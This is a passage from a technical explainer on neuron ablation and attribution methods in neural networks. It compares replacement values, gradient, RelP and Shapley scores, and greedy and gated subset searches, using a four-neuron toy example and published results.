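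Optimal ablation is also awkward for explaining a single prediction. If the average covers only one input, the best constant is the neuron's own activation on that input, the loss is zero, and every neuron looks unimportant. The constant therefore has to come from a range of inputs with different answers. The best constant also depends on which other neurons are ablated, so in principle each candidate group needs its own round of training.

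### Replacements outside the model's normal range

A network's later layers are trained only on the states that its earlier layers produce, so an unusual replacement value can activate later neurons that are normally silent. It can also change the overall size of the residual stream. Most language models rescale the stream before each block, so a change in its size alters signals unrelated to the ablated neuron. Either effect may change the model's answer even if the ablated neuron carried no information about it.

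To separate the two causes, Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, compared each ablation with a shuffled change of the same size. They replaced the output of one block of an image classifier with its mean, then shuffled the coordinates of the resulting change and applied that instead. In MambaVision-T, the real and shuffled changes reduced accuracy almost equally, with an average difference of 0.016 percentage points over 12 blocks. In DeiT-Small, another classifier, the real change reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled one in some layers, but in the first layer the real change reduced it by 1.4 points and the shuffled one by 10.1. Blocks are much larger than neurons, but the same control would work for a neuron. One could push the stream equally far in random directions and check whether the margin falls as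 much.

Even when each neuron's value is natural, the combination can be unnatural. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose the activations of two neurons always lie within a circle of radius r around their average. One input puts them at (r, 0) relative to that average and another at (0, r). Copying the first neuron's value from the first input and the second neuron's value from the second input gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, at a distance of √2·r from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues prove that such mixing can produce activations outside the natural range unless that range is a box with its sides along the neuron axes.

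Leaving the range is harmless if the change doesn't affect later computation, but it is a serious problem if the change activates a pathway the model never normally uses, because the experiment may then produce the expected answer by the wrong mechanism. To study this, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every normal test prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions depended on them.

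On a task about "he" and "she", two common measures of distance from normal activations did worse than chance at identifying the successful interventions that relied on a planted pathway. Liu and Chen did better by forcing later neurons back into the ranges seen in normal runs with the same answer and measuring how much of the margin disappeared. This worked when individual neurons had left their usual ranges but was unreliable when only their combination was unusual.

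In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on later neurons outside their usual ranges. This is encouraging, but checking each neuron's range can miss unusual combinations of activations, and the interventions changed the residual stream directly rather than individual MLP neurons.

Li and Janson doubt that staying within the normal range is the right goal. A neuron's value can usually be predicted almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so changing it alone nearly always creates a combination of values that has never occurred in the model. A natural value can also still give the model false information about its input. Testing several replacements is therefore more informative than looking for one guaranteed to be natural.

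### How often the choice matters

Several recent comparisons found that zero and mean ablation give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B and measured performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The score fell by 40.6 with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, a difference well within the variation between samples. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the top 0.1% of neurons for each of four domains in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. With each of zero, mean and counterfactual ablation, accuracy fell more in the neurons' own domain than in the others.

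*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) offers a reason why zero and mean ablation sometimes agree. In five families of models, the falls in accuracy under the two methods had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. Average activations in those models were very close to zero, so the two replacements were almost the same. In GPT-2, where the averages often differ from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. Yavuz's neurons are a more extreme case, with averages far from zero and little variation around them. A researcher can predict much of the disagreement by measuring each candidate neuron's average activation and its variation before choosing a replacement.

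Studies disagree on which replacement method is more stable. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that mean ablation of neurons gave more variable results and used zero ablation instead. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found that faithfulness varied more with zeros when only selected attention heads were kept. A keep test is especially sensitive to the choice of replacement because it overwrites everything outside a small set. The choice can also change how selection methods rank. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), gradient-based methods that did well when the excluded units had counterfactual values did much worse when those units were set to zero.

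### Matching the replacement to the claim

| Claim about the neurons | Replacement | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs their output, including any constant part | Zero | Does an equally large random push do as much damage? |
| The answer depends on their departure from a usual level | Mean | Is the mean a value they actually take, and is the input outside the reference set? |
| They carry something specific to this input | Resampling from several inputs with different answers | Do their activations vary across those inputs? |
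| They carry the difference between two particular inputs | Patching | Do the tokens line up, and does an unrelated source have the same effect? |
| The model cannot do the task well without their information | Optimal constant | Does the result hold on new inputs? |

Zeroing certain neurons is a reasonable first test of whether they carry the fact behind "Scar", but resampling their values from questions about other films is more relevant. If both tests flip the answer, a constant background signal isn't enough to explain the result. Neither test covers every value the neurons could take. A claim about all those values is stronger and needs a method that checks a whole range of replacements.

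The claim also has to state at which tokens the neurons were ablated. Ablating neurons only at the last token, as Yavuz did, tests their role in the final step towards the answer. A neuron may have helped to recognise "The Lion King" several tokens earlier, and attention can carry that result forward, so a null result at the last token doesn't show that the neuron was irrelevant.

Intervening at every token tests the neuron's role in the whole prompt, but it changes the model more. Researchers often exclude the first position. In Li and Janson's experiments, this position holds a padding token that is the same for every input, and attention heads may attend to it when no other token is relevant.

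With mean ablation, the researcher must also decide whether to use one average for all positions or a separate one for each. Separate averages preserve the structure of prompts built from a template. But if only one prompt in the reference set has a twentieth token, the average at position 20 is just that prompt's own activation. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. The model runs a new forward pass for each token it generates, so if the answer is longer than one token, the researcher must also decide whether to continue the ablation in the later passes.

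## Ranking neurons to narrow the search

There are too many groups of neurons to ablate each group, so researchers first score each neuron and search only among those with the highest scores. This candidate pool may hold a dozen neurons or several hundred. The search will miss an important neuron if its score is too low to enter the pool.

The scores differ in how many passes through the network they require and in how they treat neurons that back each other up, as A and B do in the four-neuron network.

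### Removing one neuron at a time

The most direct score is the fall in the margin when we ablate neuron i alone:

sᵢ = m(N) − m(N∖{i}).

In the four-neuron network, this score is 0 for A, 0 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D. The score is exact, but computing it takes one forward pass per neuron, plus one for the unmodified run. For the 442,368 MLP neurons of Qwen3-8B, that is 442,369 passes for a single prompt, and more if the experimenter ablates each token position separately.

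The zeros for A and B are correct, but they hide the backup between the two. *Hedonic Neurons* (2025) gives a formula for the interaction between two neurons, which for the margin is:

ψ(i, j) = m(N) − m(N∖{i}) − m(N∖{j}) + m(N∖{i, j}).

This equals the two separate falls added together, minus the fall when both neurons go at once. For C and D it is 2.5 − 0.5 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 0, because their effects simply add up. For A and B it is 2.5 − 2.5 − 2.5 − 0.5 = −3, and a negative value indicates redundancy. A positive value means that the network needs the two neurons together, so removing either one destroys the same effect and the separate falls count it twice. (*Hedonic Neurons* describes positive values as cases where joint removal does more harm than the separate removals combined, but its own formula implies the reverse.)

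Testing every pair is manageable for a shortlist of 200 neurons, which has 19,900 pairs, but not for all of Qwen3-8B, which has nearly 10¹¹ pairs. Testing pairs can also miss redundancy among larger groups. If three neurons can each replace the other two, removing any pair has no effect, and ψ is zero for all three.

### The gradient score

Suppose ablation replaces the activation aᵢ with rᵢ. The gradient score estimates the resulting fall in the margin as

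gᵢ = (aᵢ − rᵢ) · ∂m/∂aᵢ.

With zero ablation, this score is the activation times the gradient, so a neuron with zero activation on the input scores zero. One forward pass and one backward pass give the score for every neuron at every token. If the replacement values come from another input, recording them takes a second forward pass, and researchers usually call the method attribution patching.

In the four-neuron network, A + B is 2, well above the cap of 1, so a small change in A or B doesn't affect the margin and both gradients are zero. The gradient is 2 for C and 1 for D. These scores are the same as before, but computing them takes two passes instead of five.

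The match is exact because the toy margin changes along a straight line as any one neuron goes from 1 to 0. In a real network the line usually curves. If δ is the change in the activation, the change in the margin is

δ·m′ + ½δ²·m″ + smaller terms,

where m′ and m″ are the first and second derivatives with respect to that activation. The gradient score includes only the first term.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the second term and found that this curvature comes mainly from the layers after the neuron. It was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were barely correlated (0.04). We therefore can't tell from the neuron itself whether its gradient score is reliable.

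Errors of this kind can push a component out of a shortlist. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its measured effect but only 27th by gradient. The error also varies by task. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average error for the five most important components was 20% of the range of true effects on sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple, but 53% on factual recall. Adding second-order corrections in five small steps reduced the error to 3.5% on the Mary and John sentences, but only to 49% on factual recall. The large remaining error is discouraging for questions about who killed whose father, although Zhang and Wang altered the factual prompts by inserting a random token, which is a harsher change than swapping two names.

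These figures are for attention heads. For MLP neurons measured after the nonlinearity, the correction reduced the error by only 2–7%. Zhang and Wang attribute this to the neurons' effects already being nearly linear. But a small reduction could also mean that the correction misses most of the error, so the gradient score still needs to be checked against real ablations.

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two causes of false negatives, where a component matters but its gradient score is close to zero. One is saturated attention. When a head already gives nearly all its weight to one token, a small change hardly shifts that weight, but a large change could. The other is cancellation, where a component raises the margin by one route and lowers it by another, so the gradient is a small difference between two large effects. They addressed the first problem by recomputing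 the attention weights exactly, and the second by randomly dropping parts of the backward pass.

Zhang and Wang flag doubtful scores by the ratio of the second-order term to the first-order term. In Pythia-410M, flagging ratios above 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose scores were off by more than half, but nearly two thirds of the flags were false alarms. Zhang and Wang then calculate the second-order term for the flagged components. This appears to take a separate backward pass for each component. Ablating a flagged component is simpler, because it gives the exact effect in one forward pass.

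In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that a few components account for most of the error in attribution patching, and that each component's error is similar across prompts for the same task. They therefore measure a few components exactly and use the errors they find to adjust the scores of the rest.

None of this helps with A and B, because even a perfect correction would only recover the effect of removing one neuron, and removing either A or B alone has no effect.

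### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at the actual activations with an average along a path. All the neurons start at their replacement values r and move together to their actual values a:

IGᵢ = (aᵢ − rᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂aᵢ evaluated at r + α(a − r), dα.

Along the path, α goes from 0 to 1. In the four-neuron network with r = 0, every neuron has activation α, so A + B = 2α. A has a gradient of 3 until α reaches 0.5, because A + B is below the cap, and a gradient of 0 after that, so its average gradient is 1.5. The scores are therefore 1.5 for A, 1.5 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D. They add up to 6, the difference between the margin with all four neurons and the margin with none, because integrating the gradients along the path gives the total change in the margin.

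In practice, researchers approximate the integral with a fixed number of steps, each requiring a forward and a backward pass. With ten steps, A scores 1.2 or 1.5, depending on which gradient we use at the fifth step, which falls exactly on the kink.

A and B must move together, because if A moves from 0 to 1 while B stays at 1, their sum never drops below the cap, and A scores 0. In general, integrating along one neuron's own path gives exactly the effect of ablating that neuron, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, but it is a slow way to compute that effect. Zhang and Wang estimate that doing it for each attention head of a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 25 GPU-days per task.

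Arora and colleagues' published formula moves one neuron at a time. However, they report using ten backward passes, far too few to give every neuron its own path, so their code presumably moves many neurons at once. The scores depend on which neurons move together. For example, if the code moves one layer at a time, A and B score 1.5 each when they are in the same layer but 0 when they are in different layers.

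### RelP

Relevance patching (RelP) takes the same amount of compute as the gradient score, but its backward pass freezes the nonlinear part of each operation at its value on the current input and takes the gradient through the rest. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (in *RelP*, 2025) and Arora and colleagues developed it concurrently.

In Llama models, for example, the activation function is SiLU, f(x) = x·σ(x), where σ(x) rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. The ordinary gradient is the slope of this curve at x. RelP treats σ(x) as a constant, so the slope becomes f(x)/x, the slope of the line from the origin to the point on the curve at x. Multiplying this slope by x gives f(x) exactly, so the score accounts for the function's whole output, not just its response to a small change.

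RelP handles the other nonlinear operations in a transformer as follows:

- **Attention.** RelP freezes the attention weights, so scores pass only through the values that the weights combine.
- **Normalisation.** RelP freezes the number by which the model divides the residual stream. With the ordinary gradient the scores would cancel, because doubling the whole stream leaves the normalised result unchanged.
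- **Gated MLPs.** These multiply two signals, p and q. Signal times gradient gives pq for each, or 2pq in total, so RelP halves the gradient.

With these rules the scores in each layer add up to the same total.

The published rules don't cover a cap like min(1, A + B), but we can treat it the same way as SiLU. Its input is 2 and its output is 1, so we freeze the ratio of output to input at ½. A and B then score 3 × ½ = 1.5 each, and RelP matches integrated gradients with a single backward pass.

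The frozen network gives the same output as the real network on the current input but responds differently to changes, so a RelP score is not the effect of any ablation in the real network. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked how well the scores agree with real patching. For the outputs of whole MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, over 100 prompts, RelP had a correlation of 0.956 with patching, compared with 0.006 for the ordinary gradient. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

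This difference is large, but agreement with single-component patching doesn't fully test a ranking. In the four-neuron network, the gradient scores agree perfectly with single ablations and the RelP scores correlate with them at only 0.43, yet RelP gives the better pair of neurons to keep.

### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in the 1950s as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. To apply it to neurons, imagine starting with every neuron ablated and restoring them one by one in a random order. A neuron's Shapley value is the average amount by which the margin rises when that neuron returns. With n neurons,

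φᵢ = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] · [m(S ∪ {i}) − m(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i. The factorials give the proportion of orders in which exactly the neurons in S return before i.

A raises the margin by 3 if it returns before B and by 0 if it returns after B. Each case occurs in half of all orders, so A's value is 1.5, and so is B's. C always adds 2 and D always adds 1. As with integrated gradients, the values add up to 6. They are the only division of the total that gives nothing to a neuron that never makes a difference, gives equal shares to interchangeable neurons, and gives each neuron the sum of its separate shares when we add two performance measures together.

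An exact calculation needs the margin for all 2ⁿ groups. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, made an approximation practical for image classifiers, treating each filter as one neuron and replacing a removed filter's output with its average. They combined three techniques:

1. **Sampling.** They draw a random order, remove the filters in that order and record how much accuracy falls with each removal. Averaging over many orders gives an estimate of every filter's value.
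2. **Truncation.** Once accuracy drops below a threshold, they count the remaining filters in that order as contributing nothing. This makes the calculation about ten times faster.
3. **A multi-armed bandit.** The name comes from a gambler who has to decide which slot machines are worth playing again. Ghorbani and Zou keep a confidence interval for each filter and continue sampling only those whose interval contains the current 100th-highest value. They stop when the top 100 are clearly separate from the rest.

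On SqueezeNet, a classifier with 2,976 filters, the bandit reduced the number of samples for most filters from around 100,000 to under 10,000. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.988 with the ranking from full sampling.

Their best-known result concerns Inception-v3, which has 17,216 filters. Removing the ten with the highest values reduced its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, from 74% to 38%. Removing 20 reduced it to 8%, and removing 30 reduced it to chance. Removing 20 randomly chosen filters made no difference.

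Those 30 filters matter to the model as a whole. To find filters specific to one class, Ghorbani and Zou first excluded the 20% that contributed most to overall accuracy. They then compared their Shapley ranking with one based on conductance, a form of integrated gradients. Conductance moves the network's input along a path and credits each neuron with the part of the output change that passes through it. Removing the top 20 filters for "carousel" reduced accuracy on that class to 8% when the filters were ranked by Shapley values and 40% when they were ranked by conductance. The two methods required similar amounts of computation. Shapley values also did better than removing filters one at a time, which suggests that interactions between filters matter in practice.

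*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) again applies Shapley values to neural units, but computing them for a full language model is still difficult. Without truncation, one random order of Qwen3-8B's neurons takes 442,368 forward passes per prompt. An exact calculation for a pool of 12 neurons takes only 4,096, one for each subset. But those passes already show which groups are sufficient and which flip the answer, so a researcher who has run them no longer needs a ranking.

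### A good ranking for keeping can be poor for removing

| Score | A | B | C | D | Passes for n neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | n + 1 forward |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients (all neurons move together) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | About 10 forward, 10 backward |
| RelP (cap frozen) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
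| Shapley value (exact) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 2ⁿ forward |

Suppose we keep only the top two neurons. The top two by gradient score are C and D, and keeping them gives a margin of −0.5, so the answer changes. The top two by Shapley value are C and either A or B. Keeping {A, C} gives a margin of 1.5, so the answer stays the same.

If we remove the top two neurons instead, the outcome is reversed. Removing {A, C} leaves a margin of 0.5 because B compensates for the loss of A, while removing {C, D} lowers the margin to −0.5 and changes the answer. A's Shapley value is an average over many partial networks, half of which lack B. When we remove A from the full network, B is still present, so the part of A's value that comes from networks without B is irrelevant unless we remove B too.

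Sharing credit also works less well as the number of backups grows. Suppose ten interchangeable neurons replace A and B, and any one of them is enough for the full 3 points. Shapley values and integrated gradients both give each of the ten a score of 0.3, below D's score of 1. The top two are again C and D, which fail, although C and any one of the ten would have worked. A longer shortlist would include the ten, but you could not tell from their scores that they are interchangeable.

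### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues provide the best evidence that a cheap ranking can still work in a large language model. They used Llama 3.1 8B and four kinds of unfinished sentence in which the next word is a verb:

- "The parents" (are)
- "The athlete that the managers" (like)
- "The athlete that the managers like" (does)
- "The secretaries near the cars" (have)

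They paired each sentence with one that switches the relevant noun between singular and plural. For each kind, they ranked the neurons on 300 pairs, kept the top k, and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 other pairs as k varied. They counted the same neuron at two token positions as two units, so a circuit of 200 units may contain fewer than 200 distinct neurons.

With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of the same blocks' output coordinates. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the nonlinearity acts on each activation separately, which makes the activations natural units, while it doesn't act on the output coordinates this way. A neuron's output vector usually has nonzero entries in almost every coordinate, so capturing one neuron's effect can take thousands of output coordinates. The activations' scores also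 had more extreme values, so the top few accounted for more of the total.

The choice of unit may explain an apparent conflict with Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, who needed roughly 1,500 neurons to account for just half of the same kind of behaviour in Pythia-70M. Arora and colleagues say that earlier comparisons used output coordinates as neurons. But Pythia-70M is also a much smaller model, so the choice of unit may not explain the whole difference.

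The number of neurons needed also depended on the score used to rank them. About 200 neurons chosen with RelP came close to perfect faithfulness and completeness. Integrated gradients needed more neurons and took ten backward passes instead of one. RelP also did better without paired sentences, when the researchers measured each activation from zero and replaced the excluded neurons with their averages. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits built from MLP activations were again about 100 times smaller than those built from output coordinates, and Gemma 2 9B showed a similar pattern.

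The near-perfect completeness is the more informative result, because much of the effect would have survived the removal of the 200 neurons if many strong backups had ranked too low to be included. But Arora and colleagues took the neurons from the top of the list without testing whether they could drop some, so the circuit may be far from minimal.

RelP's advantage does not extend to every setting. In the MIB benchmark, circuits consist of connections between attention heads and whole MLP blocks. Arora and colleagues measured how far the faithfulness of these circuits was from 1, averaged over circuit sizes. The difference was 0.08 for both RelP and a plain gradient method, 0.10 for the better of two versions of integrated gradients, and 0.74 for a random ranking.

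### Steering neurons from the top of the ranking

The same researchers then asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 two-step questions, such as what the capital of the state containing Dallas is. For the Dallas question, they selected every neuron with a RelP score of at least 0.5% of the total for the model's five highest logits, except 12 that they excluded by hand. This left 257 neurons. They picked 23 of these whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

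They tested each group by multiplying its activations by a factor between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group. Scaling any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state.

One neuron in layer 23 had the highest score in the "say a capital" group. Arora and colleagues varied its activation from zero to twice its normal value on all 50 questions. Steering this neuron alone changed the top answer from the capital to the state on most questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

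This is good evidence that a high-ranking neuron can control an answer. A factor of zero is zero ablation, so a flip there also shows that the neuron is individually necessary for the original answer, but a flip at twice the normal activation does not. The group tests are ambiguous in the same way because a factor of −4 reverses a neuron's contribution and makes it four times as large. The researchers also chose the 23 neurons partly for their descriptions, so the results don't establish how much of the original answer depends on the other 234.

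### Checking what the shortlist leaves out

A practical compromise is to rank all the neurons with RelP or the gradient score, then ablate the top few hundred one at a time to correct their order. This improves the ranking within the shortlist but still misses neurons that the first score ranked too low to be included.

Kramár and colleagues recommend checking for effects the ranking has missed. After taking out the high scorers, the researcher ablates random subsets of the remaining components and uses the results to put a statistical limit on the size of any missed effect.

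Removing random groups can also reveal neurons that back each other up, which ablating one neuron at a time cannot. If A and B are both among the leftovers, a random half of the leftovers contains both about a quarter of the time, and removing that half lowers the margin by 3. In a large model, though, ablating half of the leftovers may break the model. Ablating a random 1% is much safer, but that group contains both A and B only about once in 10,000 draws.

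## Searching for the set

A shortlist leaves fewer neurons to search, but the number of subsets can still be enormous. Twelve neurons have only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, but ten thousand have about 8 × 10¹⁷ subsets of size five alone. Testing those at a thousand forward passes per second would take about 26 million years.

No known method finds the smallest set quickly in every network, so researchers either test every group of neurons in a very small pool or use a faster search that can miss the best set. The four-neuron network is useful here because we already know its minimal flipping sets, {A, B} and {C, D}, and its minimal sufficient sets, {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, C} and {B, D}.

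### Testing every subset

In an exhaustive search, the researcher tests every single neuron in the pool, then every pair, then every group of three, and stops after the first size where some group passes the test. Every group that passes at that size is a smallest set within the pool. In the four-neuron network, the search finds both {A, B} and {C, D}. The backup between A and B doesn't hide their pair, because the search tests every pair regardless of each neuron's individual effect.

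The number of subsets to test doubles with each neuron added to the pool, so 20 neurons have about a million subsets and 30 about a billion. Stopping early helps if the critical set is small. A pool of 200 neurons has 1.3 million groups of three, which are feasible to test on a small model, but it has 65 million groups of four.

The result holds only for the pool. The researcher never switches off the neurons outside it, so a "sufficient" set of three may depend on thousands of them.

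### Greedy search

A greedy search changes the set one neuron at a time. At each step it makes the change that looks best, and it never reverses an earlier choice. Choosing five neurons from 10,000 this way takes 49,990 forward passes.

A greedy search for a flipping set starts with the full network and repeatedly removes the neuron whose removal lowers the margin most. In the four-neuron network, removing C lowers the margin from 2.5 to 0.5. With C gone, removing either A or B still leaves the margin unchanged, while removing D lowers it to −0.5 and flips the answer. The search returns {C, D} and never tests {A, B}.

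This doesn't make the set larger here, since both sets have two neurons. But suppose we split D into two neurons that add 0.5 each. Greedy removal then takes out C and both halves of D before the prediction flips, so it returns three neurons, although removing only A and B would still flip it.

Backward elimination finds a sufficient set by starting with the full network and repeatedly discarding the neuron with the smallest effect. We need to remeasure the effects after each step. A and B both start with an effect of zero, so suppose we discard A. B's effect then rises to 3, because A no longer backs it up. D now has the smallest effect, and discarding it leaves {B, C} with a margin of 1.5. Removing either B or C would flip the answer, so the search stops at {B, C}, which is one of the four correct sets. If we had kept using the original ranking, we would have discarded B right after A and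 flipped the answer.

Re-ranking by ablation takes up to n²/2 forward passes for n neurons, or about 20,000 for a pool of 200. Discarding neurons in batches takes fewer passes, but it brings back the original danger, because a single batch could include both A and B.

Forward selection finds a sufficient set by starting with every neuron ablated and repeatedly restoring the one that raises the margin most. In the example, it restores A or B (a gain of 3) and then C (a gain of 2), which brings the margin to 1.5. Choosing k neurons out of n takes roughly nk passes.

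### When greedy selection has a guarantee

Forward selection has a guarantee if neurons show diminishing returns. Write f(S) = m(S) − m(∅) for the margin gained by keeping S. The condition, known as submodularity, is that

f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {i}) − f(T)

whenever S is part of T and i is in neither. In words, a neuron adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger set that contains it. If this holds, and adding a neuron never lowers the margin, then k neurons chosen greedily gain at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best k neurons would gain. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved this in 1978. The same argument shows that 3k greedy choices gain at least 95% of what the best k would.

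The four-neuron network meets both conditions, since A and B each add nothing once the other is present, and C and D always add the same amount.

When adding neurons gives diminishing returns, removing them gives increasing returns. So in a network with many backups, forward selection may have a guarantee while greedy removal has none. But if two neurons contribute only when both are active, restoring either one alone gains nothing, so forward selection leaves both until last.

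A large language model is unlikely to satisfy the condition exactly, because some neurons lower the margin and others need each other.

Ye, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Good Subnetworks Provably Exist*, give guarantees for greedy selection that do not require submodularity, which their problem lacks. They study two-layer networks whose output is the average of their neurons' outputs, and they let the search choose a neuron more than once, which gives it more weight. After n greedy choices, the loss exceeds that of the best weighted average of all the neurons by at most a constant divided by n. If the network is large enough to fit its training data even after small changes to the labels, the loss itself shrinks in proportion to 1/n². Backward elimination has neither guarantee.

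These results bound the loss on a dataset. They do not guarantee that the chosen set is the smallest or that it preserves the answer on a particular input, and they do not cover deep networks. For deep networks, Ye and colleagues work through the layers from input to output, removing all of each layer's filters and then adding filters back greedily. On ResNet-34, an image classifier, this cut the computation from 3.68 to 2.64 billion operations per image with no loss of accuracy (73.5%, against 73.4% for the full network). But they retrained the smaller network for 150 passes through the data, so the result is better evidence of how small a good network can be than of which neurons the original relied on.

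### The quadratic relaxation in AEVis

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) first presented the search for critical neurons as subset selection in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. They wanted to know why changing an image too slightly for people to notice can make a classifier label a panda as a monkey. Their tool, AEVis, extracts the critical neurons for the original image and for the altered one, and shows where the two groups diverge.

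For an image x, let p(x) be the network's prediction and p(x; S) its prediction with only the neurons in S. They look for the set that minimises

(p(x) − p(x; S))² + λ|S|².

The first term is small when S reproduces the original prediction, and λ again sets the penalty for size. Liu and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-complete and that a single layer can have over a million neurons, so they simplify it in four steps:

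1. **Split by layer.** They choose neurons in one layer at a time while every other layer runs in full, and then pool the choices from all the layers.
2. **Group by feature map.** They keep or drop whole feature maps, which reduces the choices in a layer from about a million to thousands.
3. **Relax.** Each feature map j gets a gate zⱼ that multiplies its activations. A gate should be 0 or 1, but they allow any value in between, so that they can use continuous optimisation.
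4. **Linearise.** They estimate the effect of all the gates from a single gradient.

The last step turns the problem into a quadratic one, and the derivation is short. Let aⱼ be the activations of map j, and let qⱼ = aⱼ · ∂p/∂aⱼ, which is the gradient score for setting the map to zero. Closing a gate from 1 to zⱼ removes a share 1 − zⱼ of the map's activations, so to first order

p(x) − p(x; z) ≈ Σⱼ (1 − zⱼ)qⱼ = q − Σⱼ zⱼqⱼ,

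where q is the sum of all the scores. Squaring this gives

q² − 2q Σⱼ zⱼqⱼ + (Σⱼ zⱼqⱼ)².

The first term is constant, so we can ignore it. The last term equals zQzᵀ, where Q is the matrix whose entry in row j and column k is qⱼqₖ. The size penalty is λ(Σⱼ zⱼ)², which equals λzJzᵀ, where every entry of J is 1. The problem is therefore to minimise

z(Q + λJ)zᵀ − 2q Σⱼ zⱼqⱼ, with every zⱼ between 0 and 1.

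The paper prints the identity matrix, which has ones only on its diagonal, where this derivation gives J. This changes the penalty to λΣⱼ zⱼ². Under the original penalty, two gates at 0.5 add as much to the objective as one gate at 1. With the identity matrix they add half as much, which favours spreading weight over many maps more than the original penalty does.

Now take the four-neuron network, with all four neurons in one layer and the margin as the prediction. The gradient scores are 0 for A, 0 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D, so q = 3 and the problem is to minimise

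(3 − 2z_C − z_D)² + λ(z_A + z_B + z_C + z_D)².

Opening the gates of A and B adds to the penalty and gains nothing, so both close. Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.1 divided by the square of the number of maps, which is 0.1/16 here. The solution is then z_C = 1 and z_D ≈ 0.99, and the printed version with the identity matrix gives almost the same values. The method therefore keeps C and D. Keeping only these two lowers the margin to −0.5 and flips the answer, although the margin hardly changes in the linear estimate.

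The mistake comes from computing the gradient only once. If we recomputed the gradient as the gates moved, A and B would stop closing when their sum reached 1, because below that point each has a gradient of 3. Liu and colleagues considered this but rejected it because each step needs another backward pass, which is slow in a deep network.

In effect, the optimisation takes neurons from the top of the gradient ranking and sets how many to take. For any given total of gate values, the highest-scoring maps account for the largest share of q, so their gates open first. The method therefore misses the same important neurons that the gradient score misses.

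Searching each layer separately can cause a similar mistake even when the effects are exact. If A and B are in different layers, each looks dispensable while the other's layer runs in full, so combining the selections from the two layers leaves out both.

Even so, AEVis improved on the usual practice of the time, which was to treat the most strongly activated neurons as the critical ones. Liu and colleagues ran ResNet-101, a deep image classifier, on a photograph of a Shetland sheepdog and a ball. The feature map that detected balls had the strongest activation, followed by one that detected dogs' heads. The ball detector responded correctly to the picture, but the presence of a ball was not evidence for classifying it as a sheepdog.

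None of the top five maps from AEVis detected the ball. Four detected features such as a dog's head and ears. The other responded to white stripes with dark edges, which puzzled the researchers until they loaded more sheepdog photographs and noticed the white strip between the dogs' dark eyes. This persuasively explains what the maps detect, but it doesn't show whether the label depends on them. Ablating the ball map and the stripe map in turn could settle that.

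### Learned gates

If we can compute many gradients, we can give each neuron a gate and train the gates. The network's weights stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts the gates to preserve the prediction while a penalty pushes them towards zero. The number of passes depends on how long training takes, and hardly at all on the number of neurons, so this works in networks far too large for a greedy search by ablation.

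Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020) made this change in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, an extension of the AEVis paper under the same title, replacing λ|S|² with λ|S|. With continuous gates, the new term becomes λΣⱼ zⱼ, the Lasso or L1 penalty, which tends to set many gates to exactly zero. The researchers also chose feature maps from the whole network together, which avoids the problem with splitting by layer.

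Wang, Su and colleagues (2018) introduced another such method, distillation guided routing, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*. "Distillation" means training one network to reproduce another's output, and here the gated network learns to reproduce the original network's output. According to *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020), every output channel (feature map) in a layer has its own non-negative gate, and the researcher trains a new set of gates for each input. The maps whose gates stay high are the critical nodes, and together they form the path for that image. Wang and colleagues applied the method to the classifiers AlexNet and ResNet-50.

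The four-neuron network shows what can go wrong when we turn gates into a set. Suppose we start every gate at 1, allow any value of zero or more, and minimise

(2.5 − m(z))² + λ(z_A + z_B + z_C + z_D)

with a small λ. Preserving the margin requires 3·min(1, z_A + z_B) + 2z_C + z_D to stay at 6. For each unit of gate, A and B supply 3 until they reach the cap, C supplies 2 and D supplies 1. The cheapest solution is therefore to have A and B add up to 1, raise C to 1.5 and close D. A and B start level and shrink at the same rate, so they settle near 0.5 each.

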